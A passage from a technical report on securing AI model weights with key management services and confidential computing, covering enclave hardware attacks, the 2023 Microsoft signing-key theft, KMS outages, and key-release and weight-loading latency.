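Keeping full copies of the KMS's key on several machines makes this worse, because the attacker can choose whichever is easiest to reach. Splitting the key between nodes, as the threshold version of dstack-KMS does, reduces that risk. An external KMS with an HSM keeps its long-term key off the enclave hardware. An attacker who breaks one inference server gets the DEK for the model it runs, but the DEKs for other models stay wrapped.

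Where the keys are managed makes no difference to the model on a compromised server, because every inference server holds the DEK and the readable weights. If a lab runs one model on 1,000 servers, and each server has a one in 10,000 chance of a successful physical attack in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 9.5 per cent, assuming the attacks are independent. These figures are illustrative, but the calculation is the same for all three options. Giving each server its own DEK wouldn't help, because every server would still decrypt the same model.

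No one in these studies stole a model's weights from an AI server. The bus attacks recovered private keys while an enclave was using them in known calculations, and Chuang and colleagues didn't tap a GPU's memory. An attacker who wanted a trillion-byte model would therefore probably steal its DEK and decrypt a copy from the storage bucket, which would be much easier than reading the weights off the memory bus.

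### Whether the vendors' replies are enough

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks fall outside the protection they offer, and both had published these limits before the attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps to the position it took on WireTap. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update.

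Intel and AMD have addressed some related attacks. Battering RAM, another 2025 attack on SGX, uses an interposer to redirect memory accesses, which lets the attacker change protected data. In its response to WireTap, Intel says that an integrity mode on its 5th-generation and Xeon 6 processors can provide extra protection against this technique. It makes no such claim about passive interposers, which only observe memory traffic. AMD's chips now check for one kind of redirection at startup and record the result in the attestation report, but according to Shen and Qin, Battering RAM evades checks made only at startup.

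A model owner still has to decide whether the physical host deserves this trust. Asad and colleagues point out that a cloud provider usually both houses the server and runs its hypervisor. SEV-SNP's threat model treats the provider as hostile when it runs the hypervisor but as trustworthy when it houses the server. That division is reasonable if the owner mainly fears remote attackers or a rogue administrator who can't enter the data centre, but it makes little sense if the owner fears the provider itself. It also falls short of RAND's SL4 condition on physical attacks.

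Guards, cameras and locked cages make an interposer attack much harder to carry out on a lab's own servers, but they don't protect a KMS that accepts valid evidence from anywhere. An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to forge evidence without going near the data centre. Physical security helps against forgery only if the KMS can verify that a request comes from a machine in the guarded data centre.

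Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and says platform owners can identify their machines by their certificates. A lab with its own servers could record each chip when it installs the machine. This is harder in a rented cloud, where the provider may start an enclave on any of thousands of machines. The lab would need the provider to supply a list of chips or reserve particular servers for the lab. Milan chips need extra care because a previous owner could have copied the root seed before selling the chip.

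*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove an enclave's location without maintaining a list of chips. The system combines the enclave's attestation with startup measurements from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind of security chip that AWS's NitroTPM emulates. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. The verifier compares the two sets of measurements, and the protocol ties them to the same physical machine. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would also need matching evidence from a TPM in the provider's data centre.

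They built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and formally proved that the design works even if the host's software is malicious. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, because the comparison requires registers for measuring software after launch, which SEV-SNP lacks. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started adopting location checks or lists of approved processors since they disclosed their attack.

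Proof of Cloud deliberately makes the data centre a trusted party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its customers' machines. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but less convincing for a bribed technician or a provider that develops competing AI models. An owner who chose an external KMS to keep the cloud provider away from the key would have to trust that provider again to some extent, although the provider already had physical control of the inference servers.

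The proposal helps least when the model runs in a customer's own building. No cloud provider can vouch for the site, and the customer's administrators have physical access and control of the host, which is all the TEE.fail attack needs. A list of approved chips would exclude unknown machines, but the customer could attack a chip on the list. The model's owner would have to rely on contracts, inspections or tamper-evident hardware, or not send its most valuable weights there.

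## Incidents, outages and measured delays

Researchers broke enclave hardware in laboratories, under conditions they chose. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives a detailed public account of the theft of a cloud provider's key from a working service. The Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, gathered evidence from Microsoft, rival cloud companies and some of the victims.

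### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

It had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A login token is a short signed record that its holder has already proved who they are, so a server that trusts the signature doesn't ask for a password. With the signing key, the group could write its own:

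1. The group made a token for the owner of a mailbox and signed it with the stolen key.
2. It presented the token to the web version of Outlook.
3. Microsoft's email service found the signature genuine and opened the mailbox.

The third step should have failed for government accounts, because Microsoft used separate keys for consumers and organisations. But Microsoft published both sets of keys in one list and hadn't properly updated the software libraries that were meant to tell them apart. This flaw let the key open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

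The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The department had written its own alert, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to premium-licence customers. Microsoft invalidated the key in late June. The group almost immediately began phishing for the same mailboxes, which suggests that the key no longer worked.

Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, including a quantum computer and an insider present when Microsoft created the key. In September 2023 it announced that the group had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, and had reached the dump through an engineer's account that it compromised in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement for six months. When the Cyber Safety Review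 Board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, or whether it had taken others, and no longer had the logs that might have shown this.

### What the theft means for a cloud-native KMS

The stolen key belonged to Microsoft's login system. The incident shows that a very large provider can protect one of its most powerful keys badly, miss the theft, and give customers a wrong explanation for months. Customers could not check any of this themselves. The theft is not evidence that anyone can copy a KEK out of a provider's HSM, because the stolen key was not a customer's KEK.

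An attacker who can forge an administrator's login may be able to carry out the policy-edit attack on a KMS without stealing a password. The known victims of Storm-0558 lost email, not keys, but Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the signing key the attackers stole could sign tokens for many other kinds of application. An owner who relies on an attestation rule in a cloud policy therefore also relies on the provider's login system. An external KMS avoids this dependence if its administrators log in some other way.

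The case is weaker evidence about other providers, because the Board found that they had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google records the tokens it issues where possible, so it can reject one that it never issued. AWS customers sign each request separately, and each signature authorises only one action.

Recovery was also easier than it would be for weights. The group lost its access to new email when Microsoft invalidated the signing key, but a new DEK can't protect weights that a thief has already copied.

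Microsoft has since moved its signing keys to hardware protection with automatic rotation and its consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). It later reported that about 95 per cent of the virtual machines that sign logins for organisations had moved as well. Microsoft has therefore chosen something close to an in-enclave KMS for its own most sensitive keys. These are the company's own progress reports, and the defences they describe address the routes it suspects the group used, because it never established the actual one.

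The Board recommends that providers log every access to such keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. A model owner could apply the same rule to its KMS. If stolen weights are found for sale 18 months after the theft, a log that covers only the last 30 days won't show which key release exposed them.

Storm-0558 has links to two older campaigns that also targeted login systems. In 2009, the Operation Aurora attackers looked for where companies kept the keys that protect their login cookies. In 2011, attackers stole secret keys from the security company RSA that generated login codes used by tens of millions of people.

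None of these cases involved model weights, an edited customer key policy or a key server that a customer ran for itself. The HashiCorp Vault flaws are a reason to worry about self-run servers, but a published flaw doesn't show that anyone used it to steal anything. These incidents therefore don't provide the missing failure rates for the policy-edit attack or for a break-in at an external KMS. A low count of public cases would also be weak evidence that policy-edit attacks are rare, because the only trace of one may be in the victim's own logs.

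### An outage that kept an old key alive

The 2016 key still worked in 2023, although Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft rotated its consumer signing keys by hand, and only occasionally. It told the Board that it stopped rotating them in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had not yet built the automatic system meant to replace that process, and it had no alerts to warn staff about the age of active keys.

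This outage involved login keys, not a KMS, but the owner of an external KMS could easily have the same problem. A failed rotation might stop the service, the team might postpone the next one, and two years later a key everybody thought was retired might still work. An owner who suspends a security task after an outage should set a date for resuming it and an alarm for when that date passes.

A model that is already running has its key and can ride out a KMS outage, but a server that restarts can't load the model until the KMS answers. The damage therefore depends on how many servers restart during the outage. For a fleet of 2,000 servers that each restart once a week, at evenly spaced times, it would be:

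| Length of KMS outage | Servers unable to reload the model | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 0.6% |
| 8 hours | 95 | 4.8% |
| 24 hours | 286 | 14% |
| 3 days | 857 | 43% |

The lab can do better than this by cancelling planned restarts as soon as the KMS fails. Its engineers should avoid rebooting a server that is only slow, because it won't be able to restart during the outage. If the lab adds servers to meet a rise in demand, those will fail too.

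The table's assumption of even spacing is optimistic, because a power cut or a faulty update can restart the whole fleet at once and may also stop the KMS. This is a particular risk for a cloud-native KMS in the same region as the servers. An external KMS elsewhere would survive a regional power cut, but the servers could not reach it until the network between the two sites worked again. A co-resident KMS does not depend on an outside service, but the power cut may destroy its key unless the owner has arranged a way to recover the enclave's state.

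### How long a key release takes

In *SECURETF*, Quoc, Gregor and colleagues (2021) measured attestation and key transfer for a system that runs machine-learning programs inside Intel SGX enclaves. They used three servers with Xeon E3-1280 v6 processors on a 1 Gb/s local network. A small key service, running in an enclave on the same cluster, checked each program and sent it the keys. They compared this with the usual method at the time, in which Intel's remote attestation service checked the evidence over the internet.

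| | Local enclave service | Intel's remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the evidence | under 1 ms | about 280 ms |
| Attestation and key transfer in total | about 17 ms | about 325 ms |

The local service was about 19 times faster, and roughly nine-tenths of the time saved came from verifying the evidence locally. Quoc and colleagues attribute the slower result to several exchanges with Intel over the internet. The speed doesn't come from the enclave itself, so an external KMS on an ordinary server in the same building would probably be about as fast, provided it verified the evidence itself.

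If the local service runs on an untrusted server, its user has to attest it before giving it any keys. The service can then approve new programs without contacting Intel each time.

Several of the researchers worked for Scontain, which develops the underlying enclave software, and the processors are several generations old. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude, with delays of hundredths of a second locally and a few tenths across the internet. They exclude the time it takes to start a large confidential virtual machine and to check a GPU's evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a much newer study, also leaves out attestation and start-up time.

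### Two thousand servers restart in five minutes

A KMS also has to handle many requests at once. Suppose a fault restarts 2,000 servers and the lab wants them all to have keys within five minutes. If each server needs one wrapped DEK, the KMS receives 2,000 requests in 300 seconds, or about 7 a second.

If the lab gave every 64 MiB chunk of its trillion-byte model a separate wrapped key, each server would need 14,902 keys. The fleet would make about 29.8 million requests, or roughly 99,000 a second.

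AWS's *Request quotas* lists the default limits for each account and region. The last two columns show how long AWS KMS would take to answer each set of requests if it worked steadily at the limit:

| Where the KEK is | Requests per second | One key per server | One key per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An external key store | 1,800 | 1.1 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| AWS KMS, most regions | 10,000 | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
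| AWS KMS, six larger regions, including Frankfurt and Tokyo | 20,000 | 0.1 seconds | 25 minutes |
| AWS KMS in N. Virginia, Oregon and Ireland | 100,000 | 0.02 seconds | 5 minutes |

The design with one key per chunk just meets the five-minute target in the three largest regions, leaving about 650 requests a second for everything else in the account. It would have missed the target everywhere before July 2024, when AWS (2024) raised the top limit from 50,000 requests a second. An owner can ask AWS to raise the regional limits. The documentation is inconsistent about whether this is possible for external key stores. A table lists their limit of 1,800 requests a second as fixed, but the introduction to the same page implies that AWS can change it. The owner's proxy and HSM may handle even fewer requests.

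A single key per server can also exceed the external limit if the requests aren't spread out. If all 2,000 servers send a request within the same second, AWS will reject about 200 of them. Those servers can retry, but each should wait a random time first so that they don't all retry at once.

Moving the KEK to a separate AWS account is a sensible way to protect its policy, but it doesn't give the fleet a new request quota. AWS counts each request against the account that makes it, not the one that owns the key.

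An owner could create the larger load by accident. When AWS's built-in storage encryption uses KMS keys, the storage service calls the KMS for every file download. If the lab stores its chunks as 14,902 separate files and adds this encryption as a second layer, a restart could produce almost 30 million requests, even though the lab has only one DEK of its own.

The cipher doesn't require a separate key for each chunk. If the lab wants separate keys for another reason, it can store all 14,902 in one list of about 477 KB, encrypt the list with one DEK, and have the KMS wrap only that DEK. Each server would then make a single request to the KMS.

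A small in-enclave KMS should handle the simpler design easily. If one service took 17 ms per server and handled all 2,000 servers one at a time, it would finish in 34 seconds.

### Loading the weights takes longer

After a server gets the key, it still has to load the model onto its GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed this for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI whose weights take up 59 GiB, on an NVIDIA B300 in confidential mode. The last column compares the slower key release from 2021 with each loading time:

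| Method of loading | Time | A 325 ms key release as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| Default loader in vLLM, a common program for serving models | 287 s | 0.1% |
| The same loader with eight threads | 57 s | 0.6% |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36 s | 0.9% |
| Their own loader, reusing eight GPU connections | 20 s | 1.6% |
| The same, with the connections prepared in advance | 8.4 s | 3.9% |

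In confidential mode, copies to the GPU within one connection (which NVIDIA calls a "context") run one at a time, even if the program tries to run them in parallel. On the B300, one connection carried 11 GB a second, compared with 55 with confidential mode off. Opening more connections recovers some of the speed, but eight of them take 5.2 seconds to open and 3.9 to close. The best time in the table leaves out most of this delay because the loader opens the connections beforehand and closes them afterwards.

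Yin and Wang describe the gap between 287 and 8.4 seconds as a 34-fold slowdown. The GPU was in confidential mode for every row, so the gap measures the difference between a poor loader and a good one, not the effect of turning confidential mode on. The default loader also took 287 seconds on a quite different GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, which points to the software as the bottleneck. Both researchers work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, and each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the figures mean little.

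Asad and Grunseid, who work for another vendor, Confidential.ai, measured large copies to one NVIDIA B200 GPU at nearly 10 GB a second in confidential mode, though elsewhere in the paper they give 3.5 GB a second. They point out that this speed matters only during loading, because the weights then stay on the GPU.

These rates allow a rough estimate for the trillion-byte model on a server with eight B200s, each holding an eighth of the weights:

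| Step | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and key transfer | Quoc and colleagues | 0.02 to 0.3 s |
| Downloading the encrypted model | An assumed connection of 100 gigabits a second | 80 s |
| Decrypting it on 16 processor cores | Asad and Grunseid's limit of 13.9 GB a second per core | 4.5 s |
| Copying it to eight GPUs at once | Asad and Grunseid's two rates | 13 to 36 s |

Key release takes less than 0.5 per cent of the total time. The estimate assumes that decryption and copying speed up in proportion to the number of cores and GPUs, and excludes the virtual machine's startup time. If the steps overlap, the total falls, but the download alone still takes about 250 times as long as the slower key release.

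The download would also prevent the fleet in the example from meeting the five-minute target. Sending a trillion bytes to each of 2,000 servers in 300 seconds requires about 53 terabits a second. The storage system would almost certainly reach its limit long before the KMS, which would need to answer only 7 requests a second.

A security rule can slow key release far more than the network does. If a person must approve each release and each approval takes ten seconds, approving 2,000 servers one by one would take more than five and a half hours. The lab would therefore need a way to approve a list of known servers in one step.

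Daily limits on key requests cause a similar problem. A fleet that normally makes 286 requests a day might have a limit of 500, to slow down an attacker with forged attestation evidence. After a power cut, the same limit would spread the recovery over four days. The lab needs an emergency procedure for raising the limit, and two people should have to approve each increase, because an attacker who wants many keys quickly might fake an emergency.
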